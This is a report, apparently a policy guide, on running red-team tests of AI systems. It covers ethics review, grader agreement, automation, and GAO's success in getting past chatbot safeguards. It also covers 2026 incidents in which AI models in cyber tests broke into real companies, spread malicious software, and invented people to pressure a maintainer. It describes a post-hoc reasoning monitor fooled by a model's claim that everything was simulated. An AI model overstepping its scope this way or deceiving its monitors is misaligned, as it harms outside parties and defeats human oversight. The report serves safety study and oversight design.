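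Some red-team tests need secrecy. For example, the insurer may want to know whether its claims staff would notice a fraudulent payment that the agent had approved. US rules let a review board waive consent if, among other conditions, the research carries minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver. The insurer's reviewer could apply the same two criteria and also require the insurer to tell staff at the start of the year that such exercises take place, explain each one afterwards, and not punish anyone who missed the fraud. Deceiving customers is harder to justify, since they didn't come to the insurer to help with its testing. For tests that don't need real people, the reviewer can require made-up customers and a block on all outgoing messages.

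### Protecting the public from dangerous results

A successful test can produce something that would help a criminal, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. The reviewer should ask whether the team needs the full answer or only evidence that the model would give it. A partial answer is safer to keep, but it may not show how serious the fault is, because models sometimes give confident instructions that don't work. If the team needs the full answer, the reviewer can require one qualified expert to read it and give everyone else only a score.

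The reviewer can also limit who sees the exact wording of an attack. Wording that makes the insurer's agent pay false claims may also work on other insurers' agents that use the same model. The findings report can describe the type of attack and its success rate, while the engineers who need the wording get it separately. The reviewer should set these conditions before testing starts, because a report can't be recalled once it has been sent.

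### A workable procedure

The ethics reviewer advises, and the sponsor decides. The insurer could organise the review in six steps.

1. **Sort.** The red-team lead sends the test plan to the reviewer and states whether any trigger applies.
2. **Quick review.** If none applies, the reviewer checks that answer within one working day. If the reviewer doesn't reply in time, the test can go ahead.
3. **Full review.** If a trigger applies, the reviewer consults an experienced tester from another team and someone from outside the company, and responds within five working days. If the deadline passes, a deputy takes over and the test waits.
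4. **Written reason.** The reviewer states that there is no objection, proposes conditions or objects to the test, and explains why.
5. **Written answer.** The sponsor accepts the advice or explains in writing why not, before signing the plan.
6. **Appeal.** The red-team lead can appeal against a condition. The reviewer or any tester can appeal against a decision to go ahead. A board member with no stake in the launch decides within three working days, and the disputed part of the test waits.

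The bereavement emails would trigger a full review. Suppose the reviewer proposes five emails, written by volunteers in sessions of at most 90 minutes. The red-team lead objects that five are too few to cover the stories fraudsters tell. The sponsor decides on eight and records the reason, and nobody appeals.

Routine tests should not need a new review each month if the plan stays the same. The reviewer can approve a series for six months and check a few completed tests in case a trigger was missed.

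### Independence and delay

Critics argue that a company's ethics body can't be independent because the company appoints it, pays it and can ignore it. In 2022, the AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted 8 to 4 against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon's chief executive announced plans for such drones anyway. Nine of the board's members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The members could still explain their objections in public, and their resignations made the decision damaging to the company.

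An employee who reviews red-team tests has much less freedom to speak out, so the policy has to provide other protection. The reviewer should serve a fixed term that only the board of directors can end early. The board should also see how often the reviewer objected and how often the sponsor overruled those objections. If the reviewer never objects, the tests may all be harmless, or the reviewer may be afraid to speak up. The outside member of the full reviews can help directors tell which. Even with these safeguards, the company should not present its own ethics review as an independent check. The Zurich case shows that a body outside business can be just as easy to ignore.

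The complaint about delay is reasonable if every test goes through a committee. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey, 2013), a guide to using the Menlo principles, acknowledges that pressure to publish and win grants can conflict with ethics. A launch date puts similar pressure on a red team, so a slow procedure will tempt people to describe their tests as routine. Under the procedure above, a routine test waits a day at most. A full review can run while counsel reads the same plan, so it may add no time. After an attack on the live agent, the reviewer could give advice by phone the same day and write down the reasons afterwards.

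No study seems to have measured how much ethics review slows company red teams, but skipping review can waste far more than five days. The Zurich researchers ran their experiment for four months and then decided not to publish the results.

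## What studies of red teams show about timing, staffing and grading

Testers at Chinese companies and universities say red teaming starts once the product is finished. *Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people who did red teaming or worked closely with red teamers. The researchers recruited them through sites such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then through participants' contacts. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions. Of the other 15 participants, six worked inside technology companies, five did research at universities, two worked for outside testing firms and two worked on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience.

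Eleven participants said that red teaming began after engineers had built the software, and four said that it came just before public release. If red teamers find a serious design fault that late, engineers have to redo finished work, which may delay the launch.

A tester at an outside firm said his team showed that an attacker could pause the sensors feeding an AI weather forecaster, and the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. Managers had at first liked the team's fabricated disaster reports and considered using them for promotion on social media, but they later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the defenders ought to win, because that would save trouble later.

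The testers in these stories had little power to insist. One government project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A different problem, one participant thought, was that internal testers who talk to developers every day start looking for faults where the developers have already put their defences. A manager told another tester to skip any attack already documented online, on the assumption that the engineers would have fixed it, although checking such assumptions is the purpose of a red team.

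Some companies tested only for what a regulator might punish. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people divided a similar list among themselves and discussed nothing outside it. An engineer at an online retailer said the company would avoid being the least compliant in the industry but would "aim to be the second least", because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

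Testing against a list of banned words is easy, but it misses harmful answers written in ordinary language. The insurer's claims agent could avoid every listed word and still wrongly tell a widow that her husband's policy had lapsed. Chinese content rules are unusual, but a company in any country can save money by testing only for what the law specifies.

### Where a second interview study agrees

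*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* covers a different group, 22 people in eight countries who had built or reused public collections of attack prompts. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. The researchers invited 16 people from industry, and three agreed to talk.

In both studies, the testers' work was not closely tied to the people they meant to protect. The Chinese testers gave vague answers when interviewers asked whom they were protecting, and few had used any research about users. In the international group, 19 of 22 studied only single exchanges of one prompt and one reply, although participants said that good testing should also cover longer conversations. Single-exchange tests would miss a customer who wears down the insurer's agent over six emails.

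The two groups differed over automation. Eleven of 15 Chinese testers had high hopes for automated attack tools but did not rely on them, and complained that the tools were inaccurate or did not fit their needs. In the international group, 20 of 22 thought of red teaming as a search through a huge number of possible prompts, a task that suits a computer. The difference probably comes from their work. A researcher who publishes a prompt collection needs thousands of attacks and can count the successes, while an employee of a social media platform has to decide whether a particular comment would cause offence.

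Neither study can show that earlier testing finds more faults, because neither compared early and late testing of similar products. The accounts are also one-sided, and the managers who stopped the attack on the weather forecaster may have had a good reason that they did not share with the tester. Recruiting through participants' contacts can bring in friends with the same complaints. Only three people from industry joined the international study, so it provides little evidence about companies. The reports of when testing began are more trustworthy than the explanations of managers' motives, which testers have to guess.

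### Microsoft's account of 100 products

The fullest account from inside a large company is Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues. It presents eight lessons and five case studies from more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

The cases need very different testers. One concerns a chatbot's replies to a user in distress, another gender stereotypes in an image generator, and a third an ordinary security hole in an outdated video component. A security engineer could find the security hole but might well misjudge the chatbot's replies. Microsoft's team concludes that automation helps to cover more risks, but that people are still needed for specialist subjects, for other languages and cultures, and for judging emotional situations. The team also built its own attack tool, which may explain why it is happier with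 automation than the Chinese testers, who mostly had to use whatever tools were available.

Microsoft's red team recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair because, it argues, the work of securing an AI system is never finished. This is sensible advice from people with a lot of practice, but the paper describes their experience and doesn't report an experiment. Microsoft did not run a second team under different rules for comparison, and the authors chose which cases to include. Readers can learn what kinds of fault turn up, but not which way of staffing a team finds the most.

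Other published exercises don't settle the question either. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier manual work by who took part. It lists at least nine works that used subject-matter specialists, four that used expert red teamers and two that used crowdworkers. The number of testers ranges from under 100 to over 1,000. These exercises also had different targets and rules, which could explain a difference in their results.

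### Manual and automated attacks on Crucible

The security company Dreadnode owns Crucible, a free website where people try to break AI systems that the company has set up as puzzles. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles over 400 days. It compared users who worked by hand with users who ran a program for at least part of the time. Each row of the table counts pairs of one user and one puzzle. The number of manual pairs is an estimate from the paper's averages.

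| How the user attacked the puzzle | Pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,300 | 47.6% |
| By program only | 160 | 76.9% |
| By hand and by program | 187 | 63.1% |
| Any use of a program | 347 | 69.5% |

The gap of about 22 percentage points is weaker evidence for buying attack software than it appears, because users chose their own method. Someone who can write an attack program probably knows more about AI than a casual visitor, and may care more about winning. Many visitors were casual. The median user made 18 attempts, and 41.1% never solved anything.

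The researchers added to the problem by labelling any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any session with ten or fewer as manual. The "automated" group therefore contains the most persistent users almost by definition. Persistence alone can produce a large gap in success rates. At Crucible's average success rate of about 2% per attempt, 18 independent attempts would solve a puzzle 30% of the time and 200 would solve it 98% of the time, whether a person or a program made them.

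The group that used both methods is also hard to interpret, because Mulla and colleagues counted it as automated even though some of those users may have solved the puzzle by hand after their program failed. Manual users who succeeded were often faster, by a factor of 5.2 on some puzzles that called for creative reasoning. But the times were measured from a user's first attempt and included breaks, so they can overstate how long people worked.

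Crucible shows that many low-effort attempts are worth making, but it can't be used to estimate how much a company's own testers would gain from a program. To measure this, the company could randomly assign its testers to work with or without the program on the same targets.

### How far graders agree

Crucible users receive a code as proof when they solve a puzzle, so nobody has to judge whether the attack worked. Most red-team findings come without such proof, so a grader has to decide whether a reply is harmful and how serious the harm is.

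Studies have found that graders disagree about whether an attack succeeded. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had reviewers re-examine a sample of attacks by crowdworkers, and the reviewers often disagreed about which ones had worked. Han and colleagues, who built a safety filter called *WildGuard* (2024), had three people label each item in their test set. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.72 on whether the model had refused, but only 0.50 on whether its reply was harmful. Refusals are usually visible in the text, but to judge harm, graders have to consider what somebody might do with the reply.

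Part of the disagreement comes from unclear definitions. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the field has no consensus on the criteria for assessing AI red teaming. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* compares four widely used prompt collections, each of which defines harm differently. One relies on people's preferences, one on whether the model broke its safety constraints, one on whether an attack produced something unsafe, and one on a fixed list of categories. Two careful graders who had learned from different collections would still disagree.

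Companies increasingly use AI models for grading. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) found that changing only the style of the replies could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful replies that an AI judge missed. The Crucible study used two AI models to identify automated sessions, and one picked 580 while the other picked 881. Companies now have stronger models, but they still need to check them against human graders on their own findings.

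### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose two people at the insurer each grade the same 100 findings. Each calls 20 of them serious, and they agree on 80 of the 100. Most of that agreement could be luck. If both had picked their 20 serious findings at random, they would both say "serious" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and both say "not serious" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would agree 68% of the time by chance.

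Cohen's kappa, a version of the score for two graders, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 ≈ 0.38

The individual cases show what this means in practice.

| | Second grader: serious | Second grader: not serious |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader: serious** | 10 | 10 |
| **First grader: not serious** | 10 | 70 |

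The two graders agreed on only ten of the 30 findings that at least one of them called serious. Most of the 80% agreement comes from the 70 findings that neither called serious.

This is the main argument for a second grader. If the insurer employed only the first grader, it would treat ten findings as minor that a colleague would have called serious, and nobody would know. Having the second grader check only the findings the first called serious would take less work, but it would catch only overrated findings and miss all ten of these. If the second grader also checked a random fifth of the 80 findings the first called minor, they would find about two of the ten. That would be enough to show that there is a problem, but not to identify the rest.

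A company with few findings should therefore have two people grade every finding independently, because a grader who has seen a colleague's answer tends to give a similar one. The control team lead can then settle the 20 disputed cases. A company with thousands of findings could use an AI model as one of the graders and have a person review every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements.

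Kappa drops when serious findings are rare. If each grader calls 2% of findings serious and they agree on 97% of cases, kappa is only about 0.23, so the insurer should keep the full table as well as the score. A high kappa also doesn't prove that the graders are right, since two people with the same training can share a mistake. Some disputes are informative. If a security engineer and a claims lawyer disagree about a misquoted policy term, the written definition of "serious" probably needs another sentence.

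### Scoring the request before the response

At Scale AI, which tests models for AI developers and other clients, graders score the user's request before they see the model's answer (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). This removes one source of disagreement, because otherwise the same request looks innocent or malicious depending on whether the answer is harmless or dangerous.

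Graders then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. A user who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only has to find a target. The two scores together determine the severity level. A working tool that scans software for weaknesses is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user had named a victim.

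Two more of Scale's rules are worth copying. Graders score the conversation as a whole, because an attacker can split a job into parts that each look harmless. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, which matters in computer security because most people who ask for help are defenders.

The insurer could adapt this scoring method in an afternoon. One score would rate the request as honest, doubtful or plainly fraudulent, based only on the customer's emails. The other would record whether the agent did nothing, revealed something or ordered a payment. The results would then show when an agent refuses an honest claim as well as when it pays a fraudster.

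Oathout and colleagues have a commercial interest in the method, and they do not report how often graders who use it agree. They report a test of six models on 1,849 prompts, in which the worst model, which anyone can download, gave harmful answers to 44% and the two best to under 1%. But an AI judge graded those answers, and each conversation consisted of a single prompt, so the results do not show how well people apply the two scores to a long conversation. A company could test the method by having two pairs of graders mark the same 100 findings, one pair with the separate scores and one without, and comparing the two kappas.

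### What four alarming outputs establish

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. The developers had not agreed to the test, so it was not strictly red teaming, but the results raise the same problem of interpretation. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which became public in November, investigators randomly assigned two of the platforms to a scenario about a bombing and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced a plan in under 12 hours. Each platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past the safeguards each time. GAO then checked the plans, as far as it safely could, through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

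ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that GAO ran the test once per platform. One success proves that the failure is possible, which is reason enough to fix it, but provides very little evidence of how often a platform fails. An approach that works only 5% of the time could still succeed on a single try.

Together, the four results indicate that a determined person could probably get past the platforms' safeguards quite often, at least in spring 2026. If all the platforms had the same failure rate and the tests were independent, a rate below about 47% would produce four failures in four tests less than 5% of the time. The results can't show which platform is safest, because all four failed and each was tested only once, on one scenario. This supports Anthropic's objection to comparing the models, which FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT,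 Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports. All four companies say they have improved their safeguards since, so the findings may not describe the current products.

FedScoop also reports that GAO went through more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies. The company's representatives said that a third had received benign answers, a third refusals, and a third answers that steered towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that his team had still got the information it was after. Both descriptions can be true, because the company counted prompts and GAO counted whole attempts to make a plan. GAO's unit is better for judging a safeguard against a patient attacker. The company's three thirds leave no room for harmful answers, so unless the figures were heavily rounded, it must have counted some pieces of the plan as benign. Scale's graders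 try to avoid this mistake by scoring whole conversations.

GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms assembled it within hours instead of the weeks or months it would otherwise have taken. To measure the time saved, a tester would need a second group to plan the same attack with only a search engine. A red-team report on one alarming output should likewise state what the team counted as an attempt and what an attacker could have done without the model.

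### When to test, whom to hire and who grades

Nearly all the evidence on timing comes from the interviews. The resistance interviewees described is a good reason to test early, because it comes from the cost of changing a finished product. If the insurer tests a prototype while engineers are still deciding whether the agent may order payments or only propose them, the engineers can respond to a bad result by changing a diagram, whereas the same result a week before launch would cancel the launch. The insurer would still need to test again later, because the model, its instructions and its tools will have changed. Someone should measure the benefit of early testing, and a company with several products could start by recording, for each finding, how far development had got and how much the repair cost.

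In the interviews, testers complain that automated tools miss what matters, while the Crucible figures support automation. Both can be right if people decide what is worth attacking and programs then repeat and vary the attack. The insurer might hire one tester who has handled claims and one who can write such a program. The interviews also suggest including somebody who doesn't work with the developers every day, whether or not a rule requires formal independence.

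The insurer can estimate what a second team would add with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams test the same version of the agent without talking to each other. One finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 faults are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at around 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because faults that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other. If the two lists had been almost identical, the insurer could have saved the money it spent on the second team or hired one less like the first.

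The measurements are strongest for grading, and they support having two graders work separately from written definitions. But the interviews show a risk that comparing the two graders would miss. If the boss has hinted that the defenders should win, both graders may mark findings down, and their kappa, which measures agreement, will still be high. To check for this, the insurer could send a random sample of 20 findings each year, without the original grades, to someone outside the company who has no interest in the launch date. If that person's grades are consistently higher, the directors should ask why.

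## Incident reports from tests that reached real people and systems

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI models had attacked outsiders during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a made-up network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its models broke out of a sealed test environment and reached Hugging Face, whereas in the other three cases the internet connection was already open.

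### Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic assumed that its models had no internet access during these tests, and told them so in the prompt. In fact, the machines in a test environment built by Irregular were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in six runs:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of the company's data.
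- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, and then entered a security firm's infrastructure.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, and stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

Nobody noticed the three incidents when they happened. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It identified the incidents on 24 July and sent notice to Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, but had still not reached one of them when it published its account on 30 July. It had reviewed 141,006 runs by then.

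Testing therefore stopped within a day of the start of the search, but about three months after the earliest of these incidents, which happened in April. Under a policy that measures only the time from discovery to shutdown, this would count as a fast response.

According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the fictional company was given a real company's name because Irregular's usual check against existing companies and websites missed the real domain, which was not widely known. Irregular often has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It now plans to recheck names before each run, agree on a written description of each set-up with the client, and have an internal team challenge its assumptions about containment.

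In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident among them, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. This brought the total to seven runs and moved the first known intrusion back to about six months before testing stopped. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, checked 9.2 million of them a second time, and found no other case as serious.

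METR's agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents. It initially runs for eight weeks and lets METR question employees, who may share confidential information. As of 23 November 2026, METR's list of publications included no report on these incidents. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's August risk report, so it does not substitute for a report on the incidents.

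### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would resemble an attack by a capable person. In planning the test, AISI assumed that agents would not use the connection against real people. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute had judged the risk that they would acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

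Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the scope in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that several cases came close to causing it.

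AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. The people running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within about an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The alert came from general network monitoring, and by then agents had been acting outside the scope for up to three days.

AISI reported the incident to GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had approached. AISI also contacted other affected parties and published its report on 4 August.

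AISI now requires a reason for giving any test internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard at AISI. AISI is also adding live monitoring, finer network controls and checks that the intended solution works. The tests in which it asked agents to hack had looser network controls than all its other evaluations, which already used the finer ones.

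UK AISI has since studied this behaviour without involving outsiders. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers used AI models to simulate every system that Astra could reach, so none of its targets were real. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

### Meta

Far less is public about Meta's case. The most reliable source is the company's short statement of 5 August 2026, which Willison (2026) quotes. A "misconfiguration by Irregular" gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a security flaw in another company's service. A Reuters report carried by The News adds that Meta was investigating.

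Other details come from unnamed people. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the other company's internal systems. The AI Incident Database notes that Meta had not publicly confirmed the model's identity or the rest of this account. A letter published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) questions Meta's containment, its ability to detect unusual behaviour as it happens, and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards, none of which Meta's statement covers.

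Irregular writes that every later disclosure concerns the same underlying issue that one customer made public on 30 July. If so, the Meta case is another result of that issue and not separate evidence of how often testers make such mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly places the problem in the supply chain for evaluations, where one firm's error can affect several developers.

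| | Anthropic and Irregular | UK AISI | Meta and Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the plan assumed | Models had no internet access | Agents would not use the internet against real people | Model had no internet access |
| What was true | Test machines were online | Some agents targeted real people and organisations | Model could reach the internet |
| Known extent | Four incidents in seven runs | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | One company; number of runs not disclosed |
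| Who noticed | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | Security team, from network traffic | Not disclosed |
| From first known event to halt | About six months | Up to three days | Not disclosed |
| From search or alert to halt | Same day | About one hour | Not disclosed |
| Whom the tester told | Irregular and affected organisations, from 27 July; the public, 30 July | GitHub, its users and other affected parties; the public, 4 August | The public, 5 August; others not disclosed |
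| What rule changed | Conditions for outside evaluators, 31 August | Internet access needs a reason; live monitoring | Not disclosed |

### Shared causes and Anthropic's conditions for evaluators

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes conditions for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic has asked all of them to commit to these conditions and says it follows them too. The conditions closely match what went wrong at Anthropic and AISI. Meta has published too little for a full comparison.

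**Nobody verified the isolation.** Anthropic and Irregular both overlooked the open connection. Under the new conditions, a cyber test has no internet access by default and may connect only to the model. The evaluator must verify this before every evaluation. The evaluator should also have the model look for a way out beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access. Internal tests need such checks too, since Anthropic found that models had also used configuration errors in its own tests, though without compromising any outside system.

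Before the test, the insurer could check whether the test copy of its claims agent can email people outside the test by having it send a message to an outside address that the control team owns. If the message arrives, the test does not start. The made-up customers also need email addresses at a domain the insurer controls, because an invented domain may belong to a real company by the time the test runs.

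**A second layer of protection adds little if one mistake can defeat both layers.** Anthropic acknowledges that it relied largely on the configuration of the environment for protection. The prompt could have been a second layer, but Anthropic had based it on the same false belief. When the configuration failed, the prompt made matters worse by giving the model a reason to treat real systems as fake.

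AISI had opened the network and switched off the developers' filters, so the only remaining safeguards were the models' own training and the caution of people outside the test. The software maintainer who refused the malicious code was effectively one of those safeguards, without having agreed to take part. Anthropic's conditions add several more safeguards. Where a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

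**Some agents could not solve the task as intended.** An error in AISI's prompt led agents in some runs to conclude that no solution existed within the scope. Anthropic's research model searched for other targets after it failed to reach the fictional one. Evaluators must now confirm that a task is solvable in principle. This should remove one reason for agents to leave the scope, but it won't be enough, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

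A human tester who finds an exercise broken can phone the control team and stop. The January incident suggests that an agent needs an equivalent, such as a command that ends the run and reports the problem. Anthropic's conditions do not mention this precaution.

**The boundaries were missing or badly worded.** AISI did not tell its agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. Irregular says that its instructions included the target's name and internal addresses, but identifying one target does not forbid attacks on others. Anthropic now wants every prompt to list the permitted targets, actions and network limits, and to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures a machine and makes the claim about access false.

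In a later experiment, Anthropic replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with and without a reminder of the scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, in 40% when it came three steps earlier, and in none without a reminder. An instruction given once at the start of a run with hundreds of steps may lose much of its effect. The replays began when the model was already off course, so an early instruction might work better than these figures suggest, but repeating it takes almost no effort.

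**Nobody was watching the runs closely enough to stop them.** Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together different failures that shared a lack of monitoring. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can easily miss rare events. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs that Anthropic disclosed in July.

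A live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action and published the harmful software at about its 1,400th.

Irregular objects that these tests are hard to monitor because the models are supposed to attack things, so ordinary security tools flag nearly everything they do. Anthropic's conditions partly address this by requiring a monitor that knows the scope of the exercise, watches the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, alerts a person and ends the run. Network activity is the easiest of these to judge in a sealed test, because any traffic to an outside system is a sign that something has gone wrong.

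An agent's reasoning is a less reliable signal than its actions. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the incidents, the live ones reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor that reviews reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The control team should not let an agent's explanation override an alarm about its actions.

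### Operational failure or a fault in the model

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and in their written reasoning they mostly treated the real systems as part of the simulation. On this view, fixing the test environment would remove most of the problem.

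Anthropic partly withdrew that judgement in September. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. But during the run, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention the possibility, but barely changed what it did. An unambiguous statement that a particular target was real did stop it from using that route.

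AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own case. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that in simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. It found similar results for other companies' models. AISI's original figures also suggest that the choice of model matters. Both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had internet access, but Mythos 5 left the scope in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The comparison is rough because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not independent.

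The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is probably right, since the models used a connection that was already open. But an isolated environment would only have hidden the models' recklessness until a later user gave them a connection. Anthropic's September revision deserves more weight than its July judgement because it went against the company's interest in presenting its models as safe.

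It is less clear whether newer models have improved. In Anthropic's simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because of awareness of being tested. If awareness is the reason, the improvement might disappear outside a test.

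A red-team policy should therefore require both an incident report about the test and a separate finding about the model for such an event. Suppose the insurer's test copy emails a real customer because someone left an old address in the data. The control team can remove the address in a minute. But if the agent also ignored the customer's reply asking why she was receiving these messages, the live agent may have the same fault, and the system owner should not be able to close the matter as a set-up error.

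### Candour or publicity

The details give little support to the idea that the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful models, which some commentators wondered about, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Anthropic's models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and Irregular writes that most leading models could easily have exploited the site in the best-known incident. The disclosures also exposed the companies to lawsuits and to questions from Congress.

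A company can disclose an incident honestly and still present itself favourably. Anthropic ended its July account with a list of differences from OpenAI's case, most of them favourable to Anthropic. It did not mention there that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which appeared in the September assessment. But Anthropic published that correction itself, along with the fourth incident and a transcript of the Mythos 5 run. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Scientific American that AISI was right to disclose its incident and called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he had reservations about the monitoring.

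Irregular's account drew harsher criticism. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, called it "full of excuses", according to The Record. The Record also suggests that Irregular may have contradicted itself by calling manual review insufficient and then promising more of it. This objection is weak, since Irregular also called manual review necessary. Korman's complaint is stronger where Irregular stresses that the incidents were rare and happened late in the runs. This explains why people reading transcripts missed them, but not why nobody had tested the connection beforehand.

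### How much these cases can prove

The published cases come from organisations that looked for a problem, found one and disclosed it, or that confirmed one to reporters. A company that has reported nothing may have had no incidents, or it may not have looked. Even a careful search can miss cases, as Anthropic's did. AISI was still auditing its past evaluations when it published its report.

Failure rates from different organisations can't be compared either. AISI's rate of ten in 122 runs is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006, but AISI counted only the runs of a single challenge in which it had deliberately given every agent internet access. Anthropic counted all the cyber evaluation runs it reviewed in which Claude could have obtained access.

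The Decoder reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documents 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information for the report. Many of the incidents may be unrelated to red teaming, but with 44 documented, the handful of cases in the news is probably a poor guide to how often agents misbehave.

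The cases also can't show that Anthropic's conditions are sufficient. No organisation has published a comparison of tests run with and without them, and OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that was meant to be sealed. The evidence still justifies the conditions that take less effort. Even without a known failure rate, it is worth spending ten minutes checking whether a test machine is online, because skipping that check has already let models into other companies' systems.

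The case for more expensive measures, such as staffing a live monitor around the clock, depends on how often agents leave their scope and how much the set-up is to blame. An independent investigation could help answer both questions. AISI, like Anthropic, has asked METR to review its incident, but in early August AISI and METR were still working out what the review would cover. Outsiders can read the Mythos 5 transcript that Anthropic released, but for the other runs they have to rely on what the testers chose to publish.

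## How a serious finding is escalated and who can stop a test

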